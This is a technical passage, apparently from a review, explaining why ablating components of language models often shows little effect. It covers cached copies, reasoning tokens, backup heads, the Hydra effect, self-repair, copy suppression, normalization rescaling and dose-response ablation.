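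The result depended heavily on wording. Cai and Cai tried 16 phrasings and built a test that a probe could pass only if the later line had picked up the right value. The probe scored at least 0.99 with every phrasing, while the models' answers were right between 39% and 98% of the time. *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (2026) also reports cached information that the original model rarely retrieves, although a reader trained to retrieve it can. A copy found with a probe therefore explains a null result only if the model also uses that copy.

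### Written reasoning

When a model reasons in text before answering, each generated token adds a position that can hold information and read the prompt again, so reasoning can reverse the outcome of an intervention. When Li replaced only the field's entries in Qwen3-8B, decision recovery was 0.00 if the model answered directly and 1.00 if it reasoned first. While reasoning, the model read the new value from the field and recomputed the decision. In one run this took 926 tokens of reasoning, compared with 249 in the clean run.

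Reasoning can also hide the effect of an ablation, because once the model has written a fact down, it can read its own text instead of the source. Cai and Cai examined 247 runs in which Qwen3-8B searched for documents to answer a question. They dropped the cache entries for the search result in which the answer first appeared, and the model still preferred the right answer to a decoy in 242 runs. In 232 of these, the answer still appeared elsewhere in the context, such as in the model's notes. But for facts that the model had read and not written down, dropping the retrieved documents reduced the log-odds of the right answer by 21.99 nats.

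The cache entries of generated tokens can hold information that the text doesn't. *MEMENTO* (2026) trains models to summarise each block of reasoning and then hides the block. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy was 66.1% when the model kept the summaries' original cache entries, which it had computed while it could see the blocks. Accuracy fell to 50.8% when the model recomputed the entries without access to the blocks, even though the summary text was the same.

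Models can write information even to tokens that have no meaning. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gives a model meaningless filler tokens before its answer to an addition problem. Replacing only the cache entries at the filler positions with those from another problem changed the answer 34.7% of the time. The model gave the other problem's answer in only 6.4% of cases, so part of the effect may be disruption. But the replacements also moved that answer up by hundreds of places in the model's ranking.

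An ablation limited to the prompt can have no effect because the model recomputes the missing result while it reasons. If the ablation starts at layer 15, the prompt's cache entries for earlier layers are intact, and each generated token can attend to them. Ablating the component during generation too prevents it from recomputing the result there.

### Testing positions and layers

When an ablation gives a null result and a researcher suspects that the information was stored elsewhere, three further interventions can distinguish the possible explanations.

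| How the model uses the source | Ablate the source late | Ablate it before the first copy and recompute everything after it | Block attention to the suspected storage positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | No change | No change | No change |
| It reads a stored copy | No change | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| It reads the source itself, late | Answer changes | Answer changes | No change |
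| Either the source or the copy is enough | No change | Answer changes | No change unless the source is also blocked |

The first step is to repeat the ablation at different positions and in different windows of layers, because a position may pass the information on in only a few layers. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how Llama 2-7B assembles a word from pieces, such as "anticipation" from "ant", "ic", "ipa" and "tion". They measured how closely the vector at the last piece resembled the vector for the whole word. Then they replaced activations at the middle pieces with those from a word that began differently. Each middle position mattered only within a window of two or three layers, and the window moved about one layer deeper with each successive position.

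Replacing positions one at a time also understated the total effect. Replacing all the middle positions together reduced the resemblance by up to 21% in five-piece words, 1.6 times the sum of the separate reductions. The grid should therefore include groups of positions as well as single ones.

The second step is to start the ablation before the information is first copied and let the model recompute everything that follows. For a fact in the prompt, this means hiding it from all later text from the first layer on, as Zhou and colleagues did. For an attention head, it means ablating the head at every position during prefill, including positions where it might write a result for later use. Reusing any cache entries from the intact run restores the copies.

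Deleting the source text, unlike hiding it, also moves the later tokens. This made little difference for Zhou and colleagues. When they closed the gap without recomputing anything, historical accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points. The choice mattered more in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026), which estimates how much one text reveals about another. Hiding texts instead of deleting them raised its estimates by 5.5 to 5.9 bits per token and would have reversed one of its main findings.

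The third step is to block attention from the answer to the suspected storage positions. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) also uses the reverse test, on models that reason in vectors instead of words. It blocks all the candidate positions except one to test whether that position alone can supply the intermediate result. This helps when several positions hold copies, since blocking any single one might change nothing.

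Both versions need a control, because storage positions may hold other information and blocking some positions shifts attention weight to the rest. As a control, Zhou and colleagues hid an equal number of tokens belonging to an irrelevant note. The test can't be run in full on some recent models. Jumle could not run the knockout on Qwen3.5-2B because many of its layers combine all earlier tokens into a single running state, which leaves no separate connection to cut.

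If ablating a component at every position in the prompt and reply still changes nothing, copies of its output at other positions cannot explain the null result. Either the model did not need the component on these inputs, or other components compensated for its loss.

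## Do other components make up for the one removed?

An ablation can remove a component's output at every token position and still barely change the answer, because other components then contribute more. Researchers unexpectedly discovered this while checking that they had found every attention head involved in a simple language task.

### Name movers and their backups

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They call the task indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing word is the indirect object, here "Mary". The model scored the right name above the other in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit margin of 3.56.

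One way to solve the task is to find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues traced a process like this through 26 attention heads. Some heads detect the repeated name, others stop later heads from attending to it, and the name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, changing only what reached the logits without passing through other attention heads. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number) contributed most to the right answer.

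They then mean-ablated all the name movers at once to make sure they hadn't missed any, and the margin fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search on the ablated model, they found other heads that now affected the answer directly. They called the eight strongest of these "backup name mover heads". In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. The other four were more varied, and two of them attended equally to both names and copied both.

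Testing a proposed circuit only with all its heads intact would not have exposed these backups. A smaller circuit without them came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, while the 26-head circuit came within 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compares their margins. If the model has a backup that the circuit lacks, the circuit fails while the model still performs the task. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest differences, the margins differed by up to 3.09, so the circuit still didn't capture how the model responds to losing heads.

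Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same three name movers again while testing a method for finding hidden backups. They used zero ablation on four samples of 96 prompts each. The margin fell by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

That rise doesn't prove that the backups kept the margin up, so Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers again while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The margin fell by a further 0.57, for a total loss of about 0.85, three times the loss from the ordinary ablation. The backups' direct contribution had risen by 1.11, so a further loss of only 0.57 suggests that other components partly compensated when the backups couldn't respond. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual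 effects.

These backups already contributed 0.57 to the margin in the intact model. They fall somewhere between the two toy versions described earlier, in which a second head either contributes all along or writes only when the first does not.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a larger model and on a different task. They used a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They measured the logit of the model's own top answer relative to the average logit. They resample-ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output at the last token position with outputs from 15 other prompts.

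For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. The researchers had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its direct contribution to the answer and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. The two measures were also only weakly correlated, except in late layers.

The outputs of the later layers explained the gap. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Several later MLP layers also lowered the top answer's score less than they had before the ablation.

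Across all the prompts, compensation was most predictable for attention layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. The share of the lost effect that the model recovered is a separate measure, and it was about 70% in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. At that rate, ablating a layer with a direct effect of 2.0 would lower the logit by about 0.6. For every layer past the 13th, the fitted compensation was smaller than the direct effect, so ablating those layers still had an effect on average.

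Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they mainly provide input to later layers. The last layers had almost only a direct effect, because few layers remained after them to respond. A null result is therefore most likely to hide this kind of compensation when the ablated layer is in the middle of a network.

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small has backups because it was trained with dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero, so the model has to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout but still showed the Hydra effect, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. It might still strengthen compensation in models that use it. Testing that would require training models that differ only in whether they use dropout.

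### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to individual heads, and from selected prompts to ordinary text. They measure compensation as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Both are values after the ablation minus values before it.

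Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2.0 on the correct token's logit, and ablating the head lowers that logit by 0.5. With resample ablation, the replacement usually comes from unrelated text and has a direct effect near zero, so ΔDE is about −2.0. Self-repair is then about −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5, or 75% of the head's direct effect. If the replacement had a direct effect of 0.3 instead, ΔDE would be −1.7 and self-repair would be 1.2.

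The same head could produce several other outcomes:

| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Share of direct effect | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0 | 0% | No net compensation |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 75% | Partial repair |
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% | Full repair, so the ablation gives a null result |
| +0.3 | 2.3 | 115% | Overshoot, so the prediction improves |
| −3.0 | −1.0 | −50% | Later components do worse without the head |

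Rushing and Nanda don't count the last case as repair, because it means that later components relied on the head. Repair and this kind of reliance can also occur together. If removing the head causes a loss of 1.0 through components that relied on it, while other components compensate by 1.5, the measured self-repair is 0.5. The measure is the net response of everything downstream, including the final rescaling of the residual stream.

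Rushing and Nanda applied the measure to models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens of its training text. A head tends to have a strong direct effect on only a small fraction of tokens, so they also averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. In every family, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. It was rarely complete, so ablating these heads usually still changed the logit slightly but noticeably.

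For two heads in Pythia-410M that looked self-repaired on average, the amount of repair varied widely between tokens. On some tokens there was almost none, and on others it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model predicted the next token better without the head. Rushing and Nanda also found a head in the same model whose direct effects were substantial but had no clear relation to the effects of ablating it. They suggest that the model may compensate almost fully for some heads like this one.

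Expressing self-repair as a percentage of the direct effect can also mislead. If a head has a direct effect of 0.01 on a token and the logit rises by 0.05 when the head is ablated, self-repair is 0.06, or 600%. A few tokens like this can dominate an average, and Rushing and Nanda found it extremely difficult to summarise self-repair as a single percentage.

The measure is informative only about heads that contribute directly to the answer. Many heads matter because later components use their output, and Rushing and Nanda have only anecdotal evidence about those. Self-repair did not seem to occur for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it.

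They also observed GPT-2 small's backup name movers copying names in ordinary text without any ablation. "Backup" therefore describes what a head does on a particular set of prompts. A null result for one of these heads on IOI sentences doesn't show that the model never uses that head to move names.

### How partial repair can still produce a null result

Partial repair reduces a head's total effect but doesn't eliminate it. If three heads have direct effects of 2.0, 0.4 and 0.02 and the model makes up for 75% of each, their total effects are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.005, so the first head still stands out. Rushing and Nanda argue that even a large proportional reduction usually won't change which components a researcher identifies as important, because a few matter far more than the rest.

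The argument is weaker for components of middling importance, and when the model makes up for some components more than others. If two heads have direct effects of 2 and 0.4, and the model makes up for 95% of the first and 25% of the second, their total effects are 0.1 and 0.3, so the ranking reverses. A researcher who kept only components with total effects above 0.2 would discard the head with the larger direct effect.

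Partial repair can also keep accuracy unchanged. If a head contributes 2.0 to a logit margin of 1.5, ablating it without compensation would lower the margin to −0.5 and make the answer wrong. If other components make up 75% of the loss, the margin falls only to 1.0 and the answer stays correct.

Averaging can hide uneven repair too. If the model makes up for half of the head's direct effect on some prompts and one and a half times its direct effect on equally many others, the average total effect is zero. Plotting the total effect for each prompt or averaging its absolute value would reveal this.

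Rushing and Nanda warn that compensation may also be complete, or even excessive, on narrow sets of prompts, which researchers often use to study circuits.

### Does self-repair weaken in larger models?

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared repair across six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. On the IOI task, the researchers zero-ablated the heads that retrieve the right name, at every token position. The top ten heads contribute different amounts in different models, so the researchers adjusted the ablations on one set of prompts until each removed a direct contribution of roughly 0.8 logits. They measured the results on 2,000 new prompts. The last column is the removed contribution minus the fall in the margin, divided by the removed contribution.

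| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the logit margin | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

In the three smallest models, the margin rose slightly (the negative numbers). Someone who tested only those models might have concluded that the heads were useless or mildly harmful, although their direct contribution was between a sixth and a fifth of the intact margin. In the three largest models, more than half of the loss reached the output, so the same experiment would have shown that the heads matter.

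Backups still respond in Pythia-12B, the largest model. When Gupta and colleagues held its most responsive heads at their intact outputs, the loss grew from 0.58 to 0.88. Yet the direct contributions of all the heads outside the ablated and opposing groups had increased by a net of only 0.07. This may be because some heads move towards the answer while others move away from it, so the changes largely cancel. The positive response is also more spread out in Pythia-12B, where 34 heads accounted for 90% of it, compared with one head in Pythia-1B.

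Self-repair can also occur when a component is damaged but not removed. Gupta and colleagues deliberately used crude rounding to reduce the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits. The heads kept working, but their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, while the margin fell by only 0.54. With better rounding, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, though not steadily. OPT, another family of models, showed the same overall trend.

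This is good evidence that a null result in a small model may not carry over to a larger one. It is much weaker evidence that large models repair little in general, because it comes from one task with templated sentences and the largest Pythia model has only 12 billion parameters. Some of the compensation in small models came from heads that had been working against the right answer and did so less after the ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair arises this way.

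### Removing blocks together in a vision model

Gupta and colleagues could trace repair because they knew which heads retrieve the name. When researchers don't know which components might compensate for one another, they can remove many at once. Kousar and Zia did this with MambaVision, the image classifier in which ablating a single block did about as much damage as a shuffled change of the same size.

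The smallest version of the model has six attention blocks and six Mamba blocks. Ablating all the attention blocks together lowered accuracy by 20.6 percentage points, 7.0 times the sum of the losses from ablating each one alone. Ablating all the Mamba blocks together lowered it by 3.9 points, 3.7 times the corresponding sum. In two larger versions, the ratios ranged from 4.0 to 8.4.

Large ratios alone don't show that the blocks make up for one another, because a model might tolerate one small disturbance of any kind but not six. Kousar and Zia therefore applied shuffled changes to all the blocks in a group at once. Real ablations can push the residual stream in similar directions and so add up, but shuffling each block separately removes this alignment, which makes the control too mild. A second control preserved any alignment by using the same shuffle for every block at the same image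 resolution.

Together, these aligned controls did 1.4 to 2.5 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, compared with 3.7 to 8.4 times for the real ablations. For the attention blocks of the smallest model, the control did 7.8 points of damage and the real ablation did 20.6. The blocks' computations therefore matter a great deal to the model as a whole, although ablating the blocks one at a time barely shows this.

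Ablating blocks in pairs missed most of the effect. For nine of the 66 possible pairs, removing both blocks together did significantly more damage than removing them separately, and in each case both blocks were of the same type. Kousar and Zia checked the four strongest pairs against aligned controls, and removing only one of them did significantly more damage than its control.

Wang and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in GPT-2 small's MLP layers. Ablating any one of them except the first left the model able to do the IOI task, but ablating all the later ones together made it fail.

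Kousar and Zia describe their result as compensation. As in the toy example with two heads, though, joint ablation alone can't show whether the other blocks contribute more after one is removed. Ablating one block while holding the others at their outputs from the intact model, as Gong and colleagues did with heads, could show whether they do.

### Recovering from a damaged input

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged the input instead of the model. They deleted, replaced or misspelled words, or inserted irrelevant sentences, in prompts for five language models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They also corrupted numbers in arithmetic sequences for two small attention-only transformers they had trained. The models often still gave the right answer. Garg and Beck treat this as a separate problem from self-repair because every component is intact and only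 the information reaching it is wrong.

To follow the recovery, they ran a model on the corrupted input and restored the clean activations at some positions. In the first layer of their ten-layer transformer, restoring a corrupted position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an uncorrupted one. Within a few layers, restoring the uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and by the late layers nearly all the effect came from restoring the final position. Restoring a corrupted position in a late layer would therefore have given a null result, even though the corruption there had affected the computation earlier.

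The small transformers could recover from corrupted sequences even though they had been trained only on clean ones. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, a model could tolerate corruption of 90% of the positions before its accuracy fell to 50%, up from 40% of the positions. Dropout may similarly strengthen self-repair, which models can develop without it.

Garg and Beck also looked for heads responsible for the recovery. Ablating four, six or all eight heads in one layer left accuracy close to normal, on average across layers. They concluded that recovery doesn't depend on any particular group of heads within a layer. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because an average across layers could hide one layer that matters, and other layers may have compensated for the ablated one. They found that each layer's attention added a roughly equal amount to the recovery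 at undamaged positions, which makes it plausible that the layers can compensate for one another. Ablating heads in several layers at once would test this.

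## Is the compensation a response to damage, or was it there before?

When a later component contributes more after an ablation, the increase may be a by-product of a mechanism with another purpose rather than a reaction to the damage. Rushing and Nanda assumed it was a reaction when they first found self-repair, but they came to suspect that many cases are by-products.

If a head adds 2.0 to the logit margin, but ablating it barely lowers the margin or leaves the answer unchanged, there are at least four possible explanations. A later component may switch on in response to the ablation, which is called recruitment. A later component may have been cancelling part of the head's contribution all along, and now has less to cancel. The final normalization layer, which rescales the residual stream just before the logits, may amplify whatever remains. Several components may produce the answer in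 parallel, so the others are enough without changing.

| Account | Intact run | Ablated run | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Head 2.0, later component 0 | Later component 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Counterweight | Head 2.0, later component −1.4 | Later component 0 | −0.6 |
| Rescaling | Head 2.0, everything else 7.0 | Everything else 8.4 | −0.6 |
| Parallel carriers | Head 2.0, other carriers 3.0 | Other carriers 3.0 | −2.0, same answer |

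In the recruitment case, the head contributed 2.0 in the intact model, and the ablation hides most of that. In the counterweight case, the head made a net difference of only 0.6, so the ablation measures its net contribution correctly and the direct effect overstates it. With parallel carriers, the margin falls by the full 2.0, and the result is null only if the experimenter counts right answers.

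### Copy suppression

The best-understood counterweight is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that, across the model's training text, this head mainly lowers the logits of words that earlier layers predict and that have already appeared in the context. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" because the model is now predicting that word, and lowers its logit. This leaves more probability for the right continuation, "war".

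The head's weights fit this description. For about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

In the IOI task, the name movers copy "Mary" to the output, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress "Mary", but not enough to change the answer. Ablating the name movers weakens the model's prediction of "Mary", so these two heads have less to suppress. The margin between "Mary" and the other name then falls by less than the name movers' direct effect, even though nothing in the model has detected damage.

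McDougall and colleagues estimated how much of the repair works this way by ablating the three name movers and measuring the change in each later component's direct contribution. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the net change, a sum in which some components' gains cancel others' losses. This figure comes from one task in one small model. The researchers also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models.

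Heads that suppress a word can also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 lowers a word's logit, head 11.10 lowers it less. Ablating 10.7 leaves the word more strongly predicted, so 11.10 suppresses it more. A researcher could therefore see a small effect from ablating 10.7 and underestimate how much 10.7 suppresses the word.

### What holds the backup heads back?

Unlike the suppressing heads, the backup name movers don't strongly lower the correct name's logit in the intact model. When the name movers copy a name, the suppressing heads attend to it more and lower its logit, while the backup heads attend to it less and so copy it less. Ablating the name movers reverses both changes in attention, and both reversals raise the margin. The connection that inhibits the backup heads exists before the ablation, but much of their contribution appears only afterwards, so they fall somewhere between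 recruitment and a counterweight.

The signal that suppresses the backup heads does not seem to be the predicted name itself. McDougall and colleagues took the change in the name movers' output, removed the part that directly raises the name's logit, and passed the rest on to the later heads. Removing that part made little difference to most backup heads, so the relevant information must lie elsewhere in the name movers' output.

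Gupta and colleagues found a similar split in Pythia-410M. As they removed ten name-retrieving heads one at a time, the backup heads contributed more and copy suppression fell almost to zero. They then removed the retrieval heads' output only from the direct inputs of selected later heads. Copy suppression again weakened, but the backup heads did not contribute more. The backup heads' response to a full ablation therefore depends on more than this direct input. Components in between may pass on the signal.

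Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first to do it also writes a signal that the job is done. Ablating that head removes the signal, so a later head does the job instead. To support this, they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backup heads began copying names. But this also removes the effect of everything between the two groups, so the experiment shows that something in between normally suppresses the backup heads, but not that it is a "done" signal.

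### Rescaling by the final layer

Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a number roughly proportional to its length. If ablating a head shortens the stream, the model divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution grows. Let s be the intact model's divisor divided by the ablated model's. If no other component changes, Rushing and Nanda show that

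change in logit = (s − 1) × original logit + s × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on it. If the ablation removes that effect and s is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Rescaling offsets 0.19 of the 0.5, or 38%. If s is 1.05, the logit falls by only 0.025, which could easily be mistaken for a null result.

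The residual stream usually gets shorter after ablation, because a head that promotes the right token tends to write in a similar direction to other components that promote it. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. The ratio s exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the same model, where only the normalization could respond, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token.

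They estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap each token's share between 0% and 100%. They sometimes describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If the model repairs 50% of a direct effect and rescaling makes up for 30% of that effect, rescaling is responsible for 60% of the repair.

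### Anti-erasure neurons

The second mechanism that Rushing and Nanda describe resembles copy suppression but involves neurons in MLP layers. Suppose an early head adds 2.0 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 1.4. This subtraction is called erasure. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.6. Rushing and Nanda call this effect anti-erasure.

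One study ablated a late head in each of four models and measured how every neuron in the last MLP layer responded. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in this layer, yet in more than 40% of the cases examined, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons that compensated differed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

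There is no reliable figure for the share of self-repair due to these neurons. Some neurons raise the logit after an ablation and many others lower it slightly, so the top few can contribute more than the whole layer's net repair. Picking the neurons whose contributions rose most also favours ones that happened to start low, although their negative contributions in the intact model do support the erasure account. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

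### An ablation as a dose

Comparing an intact run with an ablated one can't show whether a compensating component switched on after the damage or had been responding in proportion all along, because the comparison gives only two points. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* instead weakens a component in steps. It tests Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on judging whether statements are true or false. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the fact asserted.

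In each model, one or two neurons carry 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The paper calls these the core. Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the activation to v corresponds to

dose = 2(v − m) / (a − a′).

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron intact. A dose of 0 puts it at the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes true from false. A dose of −1 gives it the partner's activation, so it signals the wrong verdict.

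Any ordinary ablation of the core also has a dose, but the experimenter does not choose it. If a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and −2 on the false one, the midpoint is 1, and zero-ablating the neuron on the true statement gives a dose of 2(0 − 1)/6 = −1/3. If the activations are instead 1.5 and 1.1, zero ablation gives a dose of −6.5, far outside the range between the two natural values. The same ablation can therefore reverse the signal at a third of its strength on one prompt and at six and a half times its strength on another.

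At each dose, the paper measures how much some later unit contributes to the verdict. It gives the unit the activation it would have on the partner statement, with the core at the corresponding dose there, and records how far the margin falls. Call the result E. A positive E means that the unit supports the right verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. The proposed law is

E(dose) = own + gain × dose,

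where "own" is the unit's contribution at dose 0 and "gain" is how strongly it responds to the core. A unit with a negative gain contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and the paper calls it a counterweight. A unit with a positive gain contributes less, and the paper calls it a relay because it passes the core's signal on. A unit that switched on only after serious damage would stay flat over part of the range and then rise.

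### One counterweight in numbers

The output of neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral-7B promotes the word "false". Averaged over true and false statements, the neuron's own contribution is −0.393 logits and its gain is −0.398.

| Dose given to the core | Own + gain × dose | Predicted contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.393 − 0.398 | −0.79 |
| +½ | −0.393 − 0.199 | −0.59 |
| 0 (no signal) | −0.393 | −0.39 |
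| −½ | −0.393 + 0.199 | −0.19 |
| −1 (inverted) | −0.393 + 0.398 | +0.01 |

The neuron's measured contribution was −0.76 at dose +1 and +0.04 at dose −1. Removing the core's signal without reversing it reduces this neuron's opposition to the right verdict by 0.40 logits. Someone measuring self-repair would count this as compensation, even though the neuron still opposes the verdict. Beyond full inversion, the contribution no longer follows a straight line. At dose −7, the line predicts +2.39, but the measured value was about +1.59.

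### How well does the law hold?

The paper's candidate units were chosen before any ablations were run, by looking for weights that promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". This avoids the bias of picking units because they responded to an ablation. Of the 81 candidates that the core could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had gains close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

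The paper fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model. A slightly curved fit, a quadratic through the same three doses, had about a sixth of the lines' squared error, measured relative to the noise. The result shows that the response is smooth and close to linear within this range, but not that its true shape is a straight line.

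Two other findings suggest that the response is built into the trained network rather than created by the ablation. First, units whose input weights align more closely with the core's output tend to have larger gains, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. But this alignment predicts a unit's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so it isn't specific evidence about the gain. Second, the strongest counterweights also respond in the base models, before instruction tuning.

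The same test on GPT-2 small used two name movers as the core, along with the heads that earlier researchers had identified in the IOI circuit. Seven of the ten heads that the core could reach followed the law, all with negative gains. Head 10.7, the copy-suppressing head, had a gain of −0.886, seven times the next largest in magnitude. Two heads barely responded. The response of the last, head 11.10, was curved because it came largely through head 10.7. It became almost a straight line when the experimenters included 10.7 in the core.

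This separate task makes the result more convincing, but it is a small test, with only ten heads. Some results also changed with the analysis. Without the measurements from the intact model, two reachable heads no longer passed, and one head that the core could not influence passed. With comparison values chosen differently, all ten reachable heads passed.

### Why do the estimates for rescaling differ?

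*Every Ablation Is a Dose* finds that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the changes it checked. This figure and the earlier estimate of 30% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

Rushing and Nanda measured the rescaling of the whole logit as a share of the ablated head's direct effect. The newer figure measures rescaling as a share of the change in one later unit's contribution. If the final layer amplifies everything by 2%, a logit of 10 rises by 0.2, but a unit contributing −0.4 changes by only −0.008. Rescaling can therefore affect the output considerably while explaining almost none of the change in any one unit. It also cannot explain why the contributions of the units checked went from negative to positive, since amplifying a contribution does not change its sign.

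The interventions also differ, because deleting a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, whereas swapping in the opposite signal may not. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, the swap lengthened the stream at high doses, so the final layer reduced the remaining contributions. The 4.5% comes from Qwen at the most extreme dose, −7, while the largest share at −1 was 0.6%. These checks covered one counterweight and 50 statement pairs in each of three models.

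The paper limits its conclusion to this kind of swap and recommends holding the normalization fixed when deleting components. The low figure therefore does not justify ignoring rescaling in an ordinary zero ablation.

### Parallel carriers without repair

A model can also keep its answer without any component compensating. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, compares ablating a component with patching in the value it has on an input that calls for the opposite decision. Patching changes the score by the difference between the component's values on the two inputs, whereas ablation changes it only by the component's value on the current input.

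Suppose a model outputs "yes" when its score is positive and "no" when it is negative. The score starts at 0.5, and three carriers each add −0.5 on the current input. On the other input, each would add 1.0.

| Intervention | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −1.0 | No |
| Ablate any one carrier | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5 | No |
| Patch any one carrier | 0.5 + 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +0.5 | Yes |
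| Ablate all three carriers | +0.5 | Yes |

Patching any one carrier flips the decision, but ablating any one does not. The other carriers don't change when one is ablated, although this pattern looks like self-repair. Each single ablation moves the score by exactly the 0.5 that the carrier supplied, so measured self-repair is zero.

On the dose scale, patching gives the carrier a dose of −1, while zero ablation gives it only +1/3. The two methods give different results because patching also adds evidence for the opposite decision. A flip after patching therefore does not show that the original decision depended on that carrier.

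Khemais also trained small transformers on a lookup task in which a marker determines whether the model should use a displayed key directly or decode it first. In one of these models, patching the first layer's MLP output flipped 85% of the answers, but ablating the corresponding weights left 57% correct. This confirms that patching and ablation can disagree in a trained network, but it is weaker evidence for parallel carriers because that MLP output was the only component the search found there.

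The theory also assumes that the remaining carriers' contributions stay the same after the ablation, but real components often respond to it. Across 39 ablations in five other trained models, the theory predicted the answers less accurately when the remaining components responded more (rank correlation −0.83). Parallel carriers can explain some apparent repair, but not cases in which later components measurably change their contributions.

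### Could some components still switch on?

Copy suppression in GPT-2 small is well established, and its effect exists before any ablation. The dose experiments are good evidence that many other responses are also graded and built into the weights. It is less clear that these responses always work by removing opposition, because *Every Ablation Is a Dose* calls any unit with a negative gain a counterweight, whether or not it opposes the right answer in the intact model.

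For example, neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral-7B has an own contribution of +0.095 and a gain of −0.093. Its contribution on the fitted line is therefore +0.002 in the intact model, +0.095 when the core carries no signal, and +0.188 when the signal is inverted. The neuron does almost nothing in the intact model and helps more as the core weakens, as one would expect of a backup. The straight line shows that the neuron has no sharp threshold, but it doesn't show that the neuron was opposing anything.

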